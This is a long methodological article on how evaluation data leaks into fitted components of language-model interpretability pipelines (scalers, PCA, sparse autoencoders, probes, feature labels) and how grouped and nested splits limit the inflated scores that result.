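# Leakage through fitted bases and dictionaries in interpretability pipelines

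## What gets fitted in an interpretability pipeline, and how evaluation data gets in

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. At every layer, a large language model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a list of numbers called activations. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, that list has 4,096 entries. Nobody can interpret these lists by eye, so researchers first fit something to them. They find the directions along which activations vary most, train a small classifier, or build a dictionary of recurring patterns and write a description of each. Then they report a score for how well the result describes the model.

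A *fitted component* is any part of an interpretability pipeline whose values come from data. *Leakage* occurs when the data behind the reported score influence a fitted component, or the choice between components, in a way that the reported claim does not account for. The component then partly reflects chance features of those examples, which helps it score well on them. The standard precaution is to divide the data into a fit set for estimating components, a selection set for choosing among them, and an evaluation set for the reported score. *Strict held-out fitting* means that the evaluation set is not used to estimate or choose components.

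### From a prompt to a score

Suppose a team wants to know whether a language model represents the fact that a request is harmful. They run 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts through the model and save the activation at one layer for the last token of each prompt, because attention lets that position use information from all the earlier tokens. Each prompt gives an activation vector x and has a label y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for benign.

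In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) mostly used the last token's activation at the last layer. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) separately recorded what each attention module and each MLP module (the two kinds of block that alternate through the network) adds to the activation, in 36 models.

Some coordinates of x vary far more than others, so the team may start with a *scaler*. The usual one is the z-score, z_j = (x_j − μ_j) / s_j, where μ_j and s_j are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate j over the fit data. Even this simple step requires estimating 8,192 numbers for Llama-2-7B.

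Next the team might reduce the number of dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. If the columns of a matrix V are the first k directions, the projection is c = Vᵀ(x − μ) and the reconstruction is x̂ = μ + Vc.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) instead writes x as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary that has many more directions than x has dimensions. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for SAEs, gives a basic form in which the encoder is h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E) and the decoder is x̂ = W_D h + b_D, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, so a larger λ gives fewer active entries but a worse reconstruction. Each entry of h, together with its direction in W_D, is a *latent*. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with between about 4,000 and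 65,000 latents. To find the latents that matter for harmfulness, the team can compare each one's average activation on harmful and on benign prompts and keep the few with the largest gap.

The *probe* is the classifier. A linear probe computes p = σ(w·x + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts w and b to make p match the class labels as closely as possible. The input x can be the raw activation, the scaled activation, the PCA coordinates or the chosen latents. A threshold converts p into a predicted class, and the threshold is also fitted.

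The last item is the *feature label*, a written description of what a latent responds to. It is unrelated to a class label. In the common automated method, a language model reads passages on which the latent fires and proposes a description such as "requests for instructions on making weapons".

The pipeline also involves choices that seldom appear in a formula, such as the layer, the number of principal components, λ, and the random seed. If the team makes any of these choices by looking at scores, that choice is fitted to data, just as w is.

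### Scores that go by the name of faithfulness

Faithfulness is how well an explanation of a model, or a simplified replacement for it, matches what the model does. Researchers measure it in several ways, which can give different results.

| Score | What the researcher computes | Class labels used? |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖², where x̄ is the average activation | No |
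| Loss recovered | (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀), defined below | No |
| Ablation effect | Change in the output after deleting a direction v: x becomes x − (v·x)v, for v of length 1 | Often, through the choice of v |
| Probe accuracy or AUROC | Agreement between the probe's output and y | Yes |
| Label prediction | Share of passages where a judge, given only the feature label, correctly predicts whether the latent fires | No |

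Loss recovered measures how well the model's normal behavior is preserved when the reconstruction x̂ replaces x during computation. H is the model's average next-token prediction error, with H_orig for the untouched model, H* for the model with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ for the model with the activation set to zero. If those were 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0, the score would be 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher p than a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

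The change in output in the ablation row can be measured without class labels, but a team that deletes "the harmfulness direction" has usually found it by comparing prompts labeled harmful with prompts labeled benign. In some versions, labels are used twice. Karvonen and colleagues use them to choose latents for an unwanted concept and, after deleting those latents, to score a classifier's accuracy.

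In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show how widely two of these scores can differ. They trained probes to read a named person's birth year from Llama-2-7B. Ordinary least squares gave the lowest prediction error, 0.067 on a target scaled to a variance of 1, while ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gave 0.251. They then swapped the activation's component along each probe's direction between people, to test whether the decade the model predicted would change to match. With the least-squares direction, the error stayed at 13.7, the same as with no swap. The ridge direction reduced it to 7.1. A score that is free of leakage can therefore still be the wrong score for the claim, and splitting the data cleanly would not have revealed the problem.

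### Leakage depends on the claim

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data and is absent from the distribution the claim is about. Whether a fit causes leakage therefore depends on the claim. If the team writes that twenty directions account for 80% of the variance in *these 1,000 activations*, they may fit PCA on all 1,000, because the claim covers only that dataset. If they write that twenty directions account for 80% of the variance in how the model represents requests, the claim covers prompts that nobody has collected yet, so they need to measure the variance on activations that were not used to fit PCA.

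Emneby and colleagues fitted and scored all their probes on the same data, without a held-out split. One of their two testbeds is a small transformer trained on an artificial process, for which they enumerated every sequence of one to eight symbols and weighted each by its probability. A claim about that population needs no held-out data because there are no unseen sequences. The birth-year data, however, are a sample of 8,000 prompts, and a least-squares probe with 4,096 weights would explain about half of the variance even in 8,000 examples of pure noise. The error of 0.067 therefore applies only to those 8,000 prompts, and is presumably higher on new names. This doesn't undermine their main argument, which concerns directions that fit well but have no effect.

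Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise deciding what will be new when the model is used before choosing the split. In their example, 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people amount to 30 independent units if the claim is about new people. The harmfulness team would likewise have only 50 independent units if they had produced their 1,000 prompts from 50 templates and wanted to make a claim about requests in other wordings. Kapoor and Narayanan allow that dependence between training and test examples is harmless if the claim is about data with the same dependence. Fitting on unlabelled evaluation inputs can be legitimate for a similar reason, if those inputs would also be available when the model is used.

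*Inflation* is the damage done by leakage, measured as the score under the leaky procedure minus the score under the clean one, with everything else equal. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, and Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, both measure it on ordinary tabular data by running each model twice on the same split. Inflation can be zero or negative, so a leaky procedure does not always raise the score.

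### Estimation, selection and overlap

The harmfulness team could compute the scaler's means, or the PCA directions, over all 1,000 prompts before splitting them into sets. This is *estimation leakage*, in which evaluation examples, but not their class labels, are used to estimate a component. Training an SAE on text that includes the evaluation prompts would be another case. Estimation leakage is the textbook example of leakage, but it made almost no difference to the score in either Sharma's or Roth's tabular experiments.

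Suppose the team trains a probe at each of the model's 32 layers, scores all 32 on the evaluation set and reports the best. Each score depends partly on chance, so the best one will tend to overstate how good its probe is. This is *selection leakage*, the use of evaluation scores or evaluation class labels to choose a feature, layer, setting or seed. Picking latents by their harmful-versus-benign gap over the full 1,000 prompts is also selection leakage, even if the team then trains the probe on a proper fit set. Emneby and colleagues disclosed a similar choice: they picked the ridge penalty with the lowest intervention error and reported that error. The inflation is probably slight with one penalty to choose and 8,000 prompts, but they had no separate set on which to measure it.

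*Overlap leakage* can occur even when the fitting code is correct. If "How do I build a bomb?" is in the fit set and "how can i build a bomb" is in the evaluation set, a probe can classify the second correctly because it memorised the first. Scoring a probe on its own training prompts is the extreme case, with total overlap.

Sharma and Roth divide leakage into nearly the same categories, but by different criteria. Sharma sorts by what passes from the test set into the pipeline: inputs only, class labels, or whole observations. Roth sorts by the statistical mechanism that determines the size of the effect. Roth's third category, memorisation, also includes synthetic copies that a researcher makes within the training data to balance the classes, even though these never cross the split. Roth adds a fourth category for random splits that hide a boundary the model will encounter in use, such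 as the one between past and future data. This is really a mismatch between the split and the claim, as with the 50 templates.

*Distribution shift* is a difference in kind between the evaluation data and the fitting data. Unlike all of these, it lowers scores, and it does so even when nothing has leaked. Wang and colleagues ran what is essentially the harmfulness study. Their probes were more than 98% accurate on the 20% of prompts held out from the same datasets. They then tested the probes on other datasets. On HarmBench, which contains only harmful requests, one probe for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 99.4% to 0.5%, classifying nearly all of the requests as benign. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to wording. A naive Bayes classifier that saw only short word sequences, and no activations, scored between 84% and 100% on the original datasets.

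The drop is not evidence that leakage inflated the 99.4%. That figure may be a fair estimate for new prompts from the same two sources and a very poor one for prompts from anywhere else. The literature has no settled definition of leakage here. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as leakage when the test set differs from the population named in the claim, but they call a result's failure to carry over to another population "related but distinct".

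"Leakage" also has a sense specific to interpretability. A concept bottleneck model first predicts scores for human-readable concepts and then predicts its answer from those scores. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use "leakage" for extra information that ends up in the concept scores. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumour grade, when the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. Training can cause the grade score to encode information about spread, and a clinician who corrects the grade then changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that some of this leakage is benign, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a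 strict bottleneck therefore loses accuracy. This dispute is about what a trained model encodes, so it would remain even if every evaluation split were flawless.

### The same error in older fields

Gene-expression research met the problem early because its datasets have many genes and few samples. Around 2000, several groups reported that two or three genes were enough to tell tumours from healthy tissue with almost no errors. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, pointed out that these groups had picked the genes using all the tissue samples, including the ones they later tested on. On a colon dataset with 62 samples and 2,000 genes, one such classifier had an estimated error of 6.5% with three genes. When Ambroise and McLachlan repeated the gene selection inside each round of cross-validation, without the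 samples held out for that round, the estimated error was about 15%.

They then shuffled the tumour and healthy labels at random, twenty times, so that the genes had no real relationship to the labels. When they selected genes using all samples, the estimated error was still close to zero for a set of 128 genes. The corrected estimates were between 40% and 45%. The bias also depended on the data, and almost vanished after they removed six colon samples with doubtful labels, because the remaining samples were easy to classify with any genes. A later paper, *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques*, describes the fault as an "Information leak" between training and validation.

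Neuroscientists call it double dipping when the same data is used to select features and to test them. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues used every scanning run to choose brain-scan voxels (small cubes of tissue) that responded differently between conditions. They then split the runs into training and test halves and trained a decoder, which identified both the type of object a person was looking at and the task the person was doing with more than 90% accuracy. It did equally well on randomly generated numbers. When the voxels were chosen on independent data, accuracy fell to chance on the random numbers, and also for task on the real data. Accuracy for object type fell to about 75% but stayed significant, so that finding was real but overstated. A team follows the same procedure when it picks SAE latents using all its prompts and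 then splits the prompts to train and test a probe.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues also reviewed the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 57. They did not conclude that the 57 were wrong, since a paper's main claim might not rest on the distorted number.

Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews of this sort from across the sciences and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields, which they regard as a lower bound. When they corrected the errors in their own case study, on civil war prediction, complex models no longer appeared to outperform decades-old logistic regression. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page had reached 648 papers in 30 fields, none of which is language-model interpretability.

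## How much inflation to expect before running anything

How much leakage could inflate a team's score depends mainly on four things the team knows in advance: the number of independent examples n, the dimension d of the activations, the number of options it tries, and whether it uses class labels to fit or choose a component. Their effects are easiest to calculate on pure noise, where any apparent structure is inflation.

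### Three calculations on noise

Suppose each activation consists of 4,096 independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a team fits PCA to 200 activations. After the mean is subtracted, the 200 vectors span at most 199 directions, so 199 components explain 100% of their variance. Because the underlying distribution has equal variance in every direction, the same components explain only 199/4,096 of the variance in new activations, or about 5%.

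Keeping fewer components doesn't remove the problem. The Marchenko–Pastur law from random-matrix theory describes how unequal the PCA variances look when the true variances are all equal. Here the largest should be about 1.49 times the average, and the top ten together should account for about 7% of the total. The same ten directions capture only 10/4,096, or 0.24%, of the variance in new vectors. Splitting the data after the fit doesn't help either. If the team fits PCA to all 200 vectors and reports variance explained on 40 of them, 199 components still explain 100%.

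The second calculation is for the difference of means, a common way to find a concept's direction by subtracting one class's average activation from the other's. With n noise examples per class, each coordinate of the difference has variance 2/n, so the vector's length is about √(2d/n). *SMI* (2026), a paper on representing medical concepts, uses the general form, σ√(d(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)), as the noise term when it compares two rare concepts. For 50 examples per class and d = 4,096, the length is 12.8. Projecting the same 100 examples onto this direction puts the two class averages exactly that far apart, with a spread of about 1 within each class. For two normal distributions s standard deviations apart, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. The AUROC at 12.8 standard deviations is therefore 1 to many decimal places, even though it is 0.5 on new examples.

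Adding data reduces the inflation slowly. With 500 examples per class, the gap is still 4.0 standard deviations and the in-sample AUROC is 0.998. Even with 5,000 per class, the in-sample AUROC is 0.82.

In the third calculation, the team searches for a single good feature. It has 16,384 independent, continuous noise features, a plausible number of latents for an SAE, and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on 50 examples per class. The AUROC of one noise feature has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of √((2n + 1)/(12n²)), where n is the number of examples per class, which is 0.058 here. The largest of 16,384 independent normal draws is on average about 4 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected feature scores about 0.73. On new examples, its average AUROC is 0.5. With 500 examples per class, the standard deviation falls to 0.018 and the selected feature scores about 0.57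 on the examples used to choose it.

Inflation depends less on the number of options than on the number of examples. With 50 examples per class, the best of ten noise features scores about 0.59, and the best of 1,000 about 0.69. Trying a tenth as many features would reduce the excess from 0.23 to about 0.20, whereas using ten times as many examples reduces it to 0.07. Similar options, such as probes at neighbouring layers, inflate the best score less than the same number of independent options. Real latents are also zero on most tokens, so their scores are lumpier than those of noise features.

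Combining features inflates the AUROC much more than picking one, because the chance differences between the classes add up. If the team sums the best twenty of the 16,384 noise features, the two classes end up about 3 standard deviations apart and the AUROC is about 0.98.

### What class labels have to do with it

Unlike the last two calculations, PCA does not use class labels. People often conclude that steps without labels are safe, and for AUROC on noise this is strictly true. If the class labels are random and nobody uses the evaluation labels for fitting or choosing, the probe's outputs on the evaluation examples are independent of those labels, so the expected AUROC is 0.5 whatever the team did with the unlabelled activations. Shuffling the labels and rerunning a pipeline can therefore expose selection leakage but not estimation leakage.

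PCA doesn't use labels, and neither does variance explained, which PCA chooses its directions to maximise on the data it receives. The inflation to expect depends on whether the fit uses the same information as the score. Several of the scores called faithfulness use only activations, so a reassuring result about scaling or PCA measured in AUROC does not apply to them.

### Paired runs on ordinary tables

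Roth's and Sharma's tabular experiments provide the broadest measurements, both in AUROC. Roth used five-fold cross-validation on 2,047 two-class datasets, mostly with logistic regression and random forests. Sharma used eight small datasets, three kinds of model and five splits, for 600 paired comparisons. The table gives the average inflation; a dash means the study has no comparable figure.

| Leak | Roth | Sharma |
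|---|---|---|
| Scaling on all data | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PCA on all data | +0.001 | — |
| Filling in missing values from all data | — | −0.001 |
| Choosing features with all labels | +0.001 on typical tables; +0.018 with more than one feature per ten rows | +0.019 |
| Target encoding on all data | +0.021 | +0.024 |
| Copies of test rows in the training set | +0.013 to +0.026 for flexible models, 10% copied | +0.015, 20% copied |
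| Reporting the best of ten configurations | +0.040 | — |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | +0.045 | — |

In both studies, steps that use evaluation labels or reuse evaluation rows inflate scores by one to several hundredths. Roth's summary gives an effect within 0.005 of zero for every unlabelled step, but chaining scaling, encoding and PCA gave −0.007, so the leaky version scored lower.

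Target encoding, which replaces a category with the average label of its members, shows the role of n directly. Sharma added a meaningless categorical variable to each dataset and varied how many rows shared each value. Logistic regression gained 0.059 with about two rows per value and 0.006 with fifty. When c rows share a value, an evaluation row's own label makes up roughly 1/c of the average, so the leak shrinks as c grows.

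Inflation also depends on the kind of model. In Roth's experiments, the gap in inflation between logistic regression and an unrestricted decision tree widened from 0.011 to 0.064 as the share of copied rows rose from 5% to 30%. Sharma also found that copied rows inflated scores more for random forests (0.026) than for logistic regression (0.007). Feature selection instead gave logistic regression the larger gain, about 0.025 compared with 0.007 for random forests, perhaps because a forest can ignore many useless features by itself.

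The +0.040 for peeking, Roth's term for reporting the best of ten configurations on the test data, is probably too high an estimate of leakage. The clean run it is compared with picks one configuration at random. Some of the ten really are better models, so selecting without the test data would also beat a random pick. The gap was still 0.035 at 100,000 rows, and Roth attributes 92% of that to real differences between configurations.

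At 2,000 rows, Roth attributes 88% of the gap to noise. That estimate assumes that the best-of-ten-seeds effect measures only noise, but the seed results don't fit that assumption well. Noise should shrink as 1/√n, which would reduce the seed effect from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to about 0.037 at 5,000. The measured value at 5,000 was 0.007, though on a different group of datasets. In a separate run, the gain from ten seeds was only 0.016 for random forests and zero for logistic regression, where every seed leads to the same solution. The direction of these effects is well supported, but their size at a given n is much less certain.

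When Roth combined four leaks in one pipeline, the total inflation was smaller than the sum of their separate effects in 92% of datasets, so inflation from several leaks can't simply be added up.

### When steps without labels do bias the score

*On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) shows that the near-zero averages do not hold in general. It disputes a leading textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, which says researchers may select the highest-variance features before cross-validation because the filter ignores the labels.

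In their main example, the outcome is a weighted sum of p features. The researcher computes each feature's variance over the training and validation data together, keeps the eight features with the highest variance, and fits a linear regression on the training data. In all their simulations, the validation error was higher than the error on new data, so the leak made the model look worse than it was. This happens because a feature sometimes passes the filter when a validation example has an extreme value on it. That value then multiplies any mistake in the feature's coefficient. New examples have more ordinary values, so the same mistake produces a smaller error.

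In a simplified version with one selected feature and one validation example, the bias provably disappears as the number of examples n grows with the number of features p fixed. If p grows with n fixed, the bias approaches p/n and so increases without limit. However, a large p, as with activations, doesn't make the bias large relative to the total error in this model. The outcome is a sum over all p features, so its variance is also about p, and the bias is only about 1/n of the total error, or 2% for 50 examples. A bias this small can still change which model a researcher chooses. In one simulation with 100 features and 20 to 25 training examples, a researcher comparing average validation errors would have discarded the regression in favour of always predicting zero, although the regression did better on new data.

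In another of Moscovich and Rosset's examples, the bias has the opposite sign. The researcher merges categories that appear only once in the whole dataset and predicts the average outcome for everything in the merged group. A validation example counts towards its own category's total, so its category is less likely to be merged than the category of a new example. With no noise in the outcomes, one validation example at a time and as many training examples as categories, the validation error is too low by about 0.37 when the category averages have a variance of 1. Moscovich and Rosset also construct an artificial transformation that leaves every point in the dataset unchanged and maps any other point to a constant. It gives a perfect validation score and a useless model at any sample size, so no bound can cover all preprocessing steps that don't use labels.

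Hornung, Bernau and colleagues (2015), in *A measure of the impact of CV incompleteness on prediction error estimation*, tested PCA on 20 molecular datasets with 30 to 121 samples each, most of them with thousands of variables. They compared the cross-validated error when PCA was fitted once on all samples, which leaks test data, with the error when it was refitted in every round. With five folds and a random forest, the leaky error was 6% to 10% lower on average. With linear discriminant analysis, a linear classifier, it was 8% lower for two components and no lower for ten or more. On several individual datasets the error fell by more than 20%, which they class as a strong effect.

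Those averages can depend on a few datasets. The effect for the random forest with ten components fell to zero when Hornung and colleagues removed three datasets. Part of the gap may also come from fitting PCA on more samples, which can improve the components. Hornung and colleagues found no noteworthy bias from normalising the data on all samples. Choosing the five best variables using all the labels caused far more bias, reducing the estimated error by 59% on four of the datasets.

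The ordering is similar in brain imaging. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, predicted people's traits from the connections between their brain regions. In a dataset of about 400 to 600 people, using everyone's data to choose the connections raised the correlation between predicted and actual attention problems from 0.01 to 0.48. For age, the correlation was already 0.80 in the model without leakage, and it rose by only 0.03. Using all the data to correct for differences between scanning sites made almost no difference. Using all the data to remove the influence of covariates lowered the correlations by up to 0.09.

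The contrast between age and attention problems suggests that leakage inflates results most where there is little real signal. Leakage can add at most two percentage points to the accuracy of a harmfulness probe that is truly 98% accurate, but it could entirely account for a weak result on a subtle concept.

Rosenblatt and colleagues also compared the models' coefficients. After leaky feature selection, the median correlation with the clean coefficients was between 0.39 and 0.72, depending on the dataset and trait. Putting members of the same family on both sides of the split raised scores by at most 0.02, but the coefficients' correlation with the clean ones was only 0.79 to 0.94. A leak that barely changes the score can still matter in interpretability, where the direction is often the finding.

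In *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026) tried to detect autism in 871 people from 17 scanning sites, testing on one held-out site at a time. Their reference models used 6,670 connection values per person. Standardising the held-out site with its own unlabelled scans raised the AUROC of a random forest by 0.031 and that of a combined model by 0.024, but did not improve a graph neural network. These figures are upper limits on how much the unlabelled scans can help, because the strict alternative left the held-out site uncorrected. The procedure is legitimate transductive fitting if a new clinic would have a batch of scans before making its first diagnosis.

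### From tables to activations

The typical dataset in Roth's study has 18 features and about 1,900 rows, or about one feature per hundred rows. A team with 200 prompts and activations of dimension 4,096 has about twenty features per row, roughly two thousand times the ratio in Roth's data. Neither Roth nor Sharma tested neural networks or activation data, and Roth leaves open whether the results extend beyond tabular data. The claims below about language models are therefore mostly inference.

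The ordering probably carries over, because it rests on the same logic as the noise calculations, but the sizes probably don't. Roth's inflation from feature selection rose from almost nothing to 0.018 once there was more than one feature per ten rows, and reached 0.10 on some datasets with about as many features as rows. Choosing among 16,384 latents with 200 prompts is far beyond that range. The tabular results on copied rows also understate the risk for linear probes. Copies had little effect on logistic regression there because 18 weights cannot memorise 1,900 rows, but 4,096 weights can fit any labelling of 200 distinct prompts in general position.

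Counting coordinates also overstates the danger because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) measures this with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the PCA directions. It equals d if all directions vary equally and 1 if a single direction has all the variance. For the difference of means, the participation ratio replaces d in the formula, because the squared length of the chance difference is proportional to Σλ and the variance along it is about Σλ²/Σλ. Dividing the first by the second leaves the participation ratio.

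Measured ratios are far below the width of the models. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) recorded activations on 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text in six models and gives final-layer ratios of 113, 23 and 31 for the three whose variance is spread comparatively widely. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that the ratio for prompt-related subspaces does not rise with width in models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. But models differ a great deal. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that some need only one or two components to explain 50% to 90% of the variance in their middle layers, because a few coordinates take huge values, while others need hundreds at every layer. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that what a single layer adds in Llama is concentrated in about 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions.

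The next table gives the approximate in-sample AUROC of a difference-of-means direction when the classes do not differ. The held-out value is 0.5 throughout.

| Participation ratio | 50 per class | 500 per class | 5,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.998 | 0.82 |
| 113 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 23 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

A realistic participation ratio makes the leak smaller, but with 50 examples per class it is still large. The lower rows are for raw activations and a plain difference of means. Scaling every coordinate to the same variance tends to raise the ratio, because a few large coordinates no longer dominate as much. A probe trained without a penalty on its weights can exploit directions in which the activations hardly vary, so the top row is a better guide for such a probe.

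The participation ratio is also an estimate from data and cannot exceed n − 1. For the 200 noise vectors at the start of this section, it would be about 190 instead of 4,096. A team should therefore estimate it on a large sample of text, as *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* does, rather than on its own few hundred prompts.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a direction in a model's activations can separate prompts that look like evaluations from ordinary use, with 100 test prompts of each kind. Randomly drawn directions averaged an AUROC of about 0.5 at every layer of all six models, as theory predicts. This rules out the possibility that any direction at all would separate the two groups. It would not reveal selection leakage, because nobody picked the random directions for their scores. With the same 100 prompts per class, the best of 16,384 independent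 noise features would reach an AUROC of about 0.66.

The value of n also needs correcting, which usually raises the expected inflation, because prompts from one template are not independent. For groups of m examples with correlation ρ inside each group, the usual formula for the effective number of examples is n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Suppose each of the harmfulness team's 50 templates produced 20 prompts of a single class. If ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 95 independent prompts, or 48 per class. The team should therefore use the first column of the table instead of the middle column for 500 prompts per class, even before accounting for near-copies that land on both sides of a random split.

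## Splitting the prompts so that no near-copy crosses

A team should split the prompts before fitting anything, because the scaler, the PCA basis, the SAE and the probe all depend on the split. If near-copies end up on both sides, careful fitting cannot undo the overlap leakage.

### Finding the independent unit

An activation dataset usually has one row per token, prompt or answer, and these rows are rarely independent. If a result is claimed to hold for new instances of something that several rows share, such as a prompt, all the rows that share an instance should go on the same side of the split.

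Tokens are almost never the right unit to split on, because attention makes activations at neighbouring positions partly encode the same text. If a team shuffles a million tokens from 1,000 documents and holds out 20%, practically every document ends up on both sides of the split.

Near-copies of whole answers can also cross a split. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tests whether activations encode the correctness of an answer. It uses 817 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer in five wordings, which makes 8,170 rows. Four of the wordings only add an opening such as "To be precise". Under a random 80/20 split of the rows, more than 99% of the evaluation rows would have another wording of the same answer in the fit set. The study instead kept all rows for a question in the same fold, and its probe reached an AUROC of 0.926 on reworded answers to unseen questions, compared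 with 0.998 on its training data.

| Data | What the rows share | Keep together |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens from running text | Surrounding context | The document, with its reposts and excerpts |
| Several answers to one question | The question and its difficulty | The question |
| Contrast pairs | Everything except the contrasted detail | The pair |
| Templated prompts | Most of the wording | All fillings of the template |
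| Chat turns | The earlier turns | The conversation |
| Text or speech from known people | Style and favourite topics | The speaker |

Several of these units can apply at once, and the claim determines how coarse the unit has to be. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) holds out one of eight scenario types at a time for its templated prompts, so all the prompts set in a company, for example, are in the same fold. It uses random folds for its other dataset. Accuracy on the templated prompts therefore measures generalization to new kinds of scenario, while accuracy on the other dataset measures generalization to new items from a familiar pool.

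Two fillings of the same template can count as copies if they share most of what matters for the task. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a dataset of scanned documents, treats them as copies because the task is to recognise the type of document, which depends mostly on layout. Two purchase orders on the same form share nearly everything that matters for that task. The same reasoning applies to a harmfulness probe if the template's wording reveals the class. A claim that extends to other wordings also needs new wordings in the evaluation set. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a direction that worked on the original questions fell to an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases.

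### How many sets, and what they cost

The fit, selection and evaluation sets should each contain only whole units. Baygin and colleagues point out that data used to decide when to stop training counts as selection data, even if the team calls it something else.

A feature label is also fitted, so the passages a language model reads to write it must not come from the evaluation set. They can often come from the fit set, but a separate labelling set is safer if the SAE had so little training data that a latent may fire on a passage only because the SAE memorised it. A team using a public SAE without access to its training text also needs its own passages. If the team writes several candidate labels and keeps the best, it should compare them on the selection set.

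Splitting by unit leaves each set with much less independent data than its row count suggests. If the harmfulness team splits its 50 templates 60/20/20, the evaluation set has ten templates and 200 prompts. With the within-template correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, those prompts carry about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the AUROC of a probe with no real signal has a standard error of about 0.14. Treating the 200 prompts as independent would understate that error as 0.04.

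Grouped cross-validation makes better use of scarce data. The team divides the templates into five folds of ten, refits every component on four folds, scores the fifth, and repeats until each template has been scored once. By the same calculation, the standard error falls to about 0.06. The true figure is somewhat higher because the five fits share training data. Hai and Li (2026) found in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* that, on pure noise, cross-validation raised the standard deviation of the AUROC to between 1.2 and 1.3 times the value given by the usual formula.

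Repeating the procedure with new random folds doesn't create new data. When Hai and Li treated five such repeats as independent, a test meant to give 5% false positives gave 22% to 37%. The assignment of units to folds can also decide a borderline result. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) measures how much a model's hidden states help predict whether its answer will be correct. Across 31 ways of assigning questions to folds, the gain in AUROC stayed between 0.052 and 0.064, but its confidence interval excluded zero in only 16.

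If the team also has to choose a layer, it needs nested cross-validation. Inside each outer training portion, a second round of grouped folds picks the layer. The team then refits at that layer and scores the outer fold, which played no part in the choice. With K_o outer folds, K_i inner folds and m options, this takes K_o(K_i·m + 1) fits, or 805 for five folds at each level and 32 layers. That many fits take little compute for linear probes on saved activations, but refitting an SAE even five times may take too much, so an SAE usually needs a fixed fit set. The nested score measures the whole procedure rather than any one probe, since different outer folds may select different layers.

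### Contrast pairs split by row

Contrast pairs show how much harm splitting by the wrong unit can do. Fact-checking systems often begin by having a language model break a passage into short claims. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) tested whether the model sometimes replaces what the passage says with information from its training. Yen had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write biographies of 191 well-known people, then altered a year in the 176 that contained one. When the instructions invited the model to correct errors, 4.3% of its claims contradicted the passage in this way. Under five other instructions, the figure was between 0.2% and 0.5%.

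Yen then tested whether a probe for ordinary conflicts between context and memory would also detect these cases. Yen trained a logistic-regression probe at each layer on 852 activations from NQ-Swap, a question-answering dataset that gives each question two versions of a passage, one with the real answer and one with a substitute that conflicts with the model's memory.

A random split by row often put one version of an example in the training set and the other in the test set. With that split, held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below chance. When Yen kept both versions of each example on the same side, accuracy was 0.56. The random split therefore lowered measured accuracy by about 0.32 instead of inflating it.

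We can write the activation of one version as u + yδ, where u is what the two versions share, δ is the effect of the conflict, and y is +1 with a conflict and −1 without. A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred training rows using u, in effect memorising which questions go with "conflict". If the other version is in the test set, it has nearly the same u but the opposite label, so the probe gets it wrong unless δ is strong enough to outweigh the memorised part. If both versions are in the training set, u does not distinguish them, so the probe has to rely on δ.

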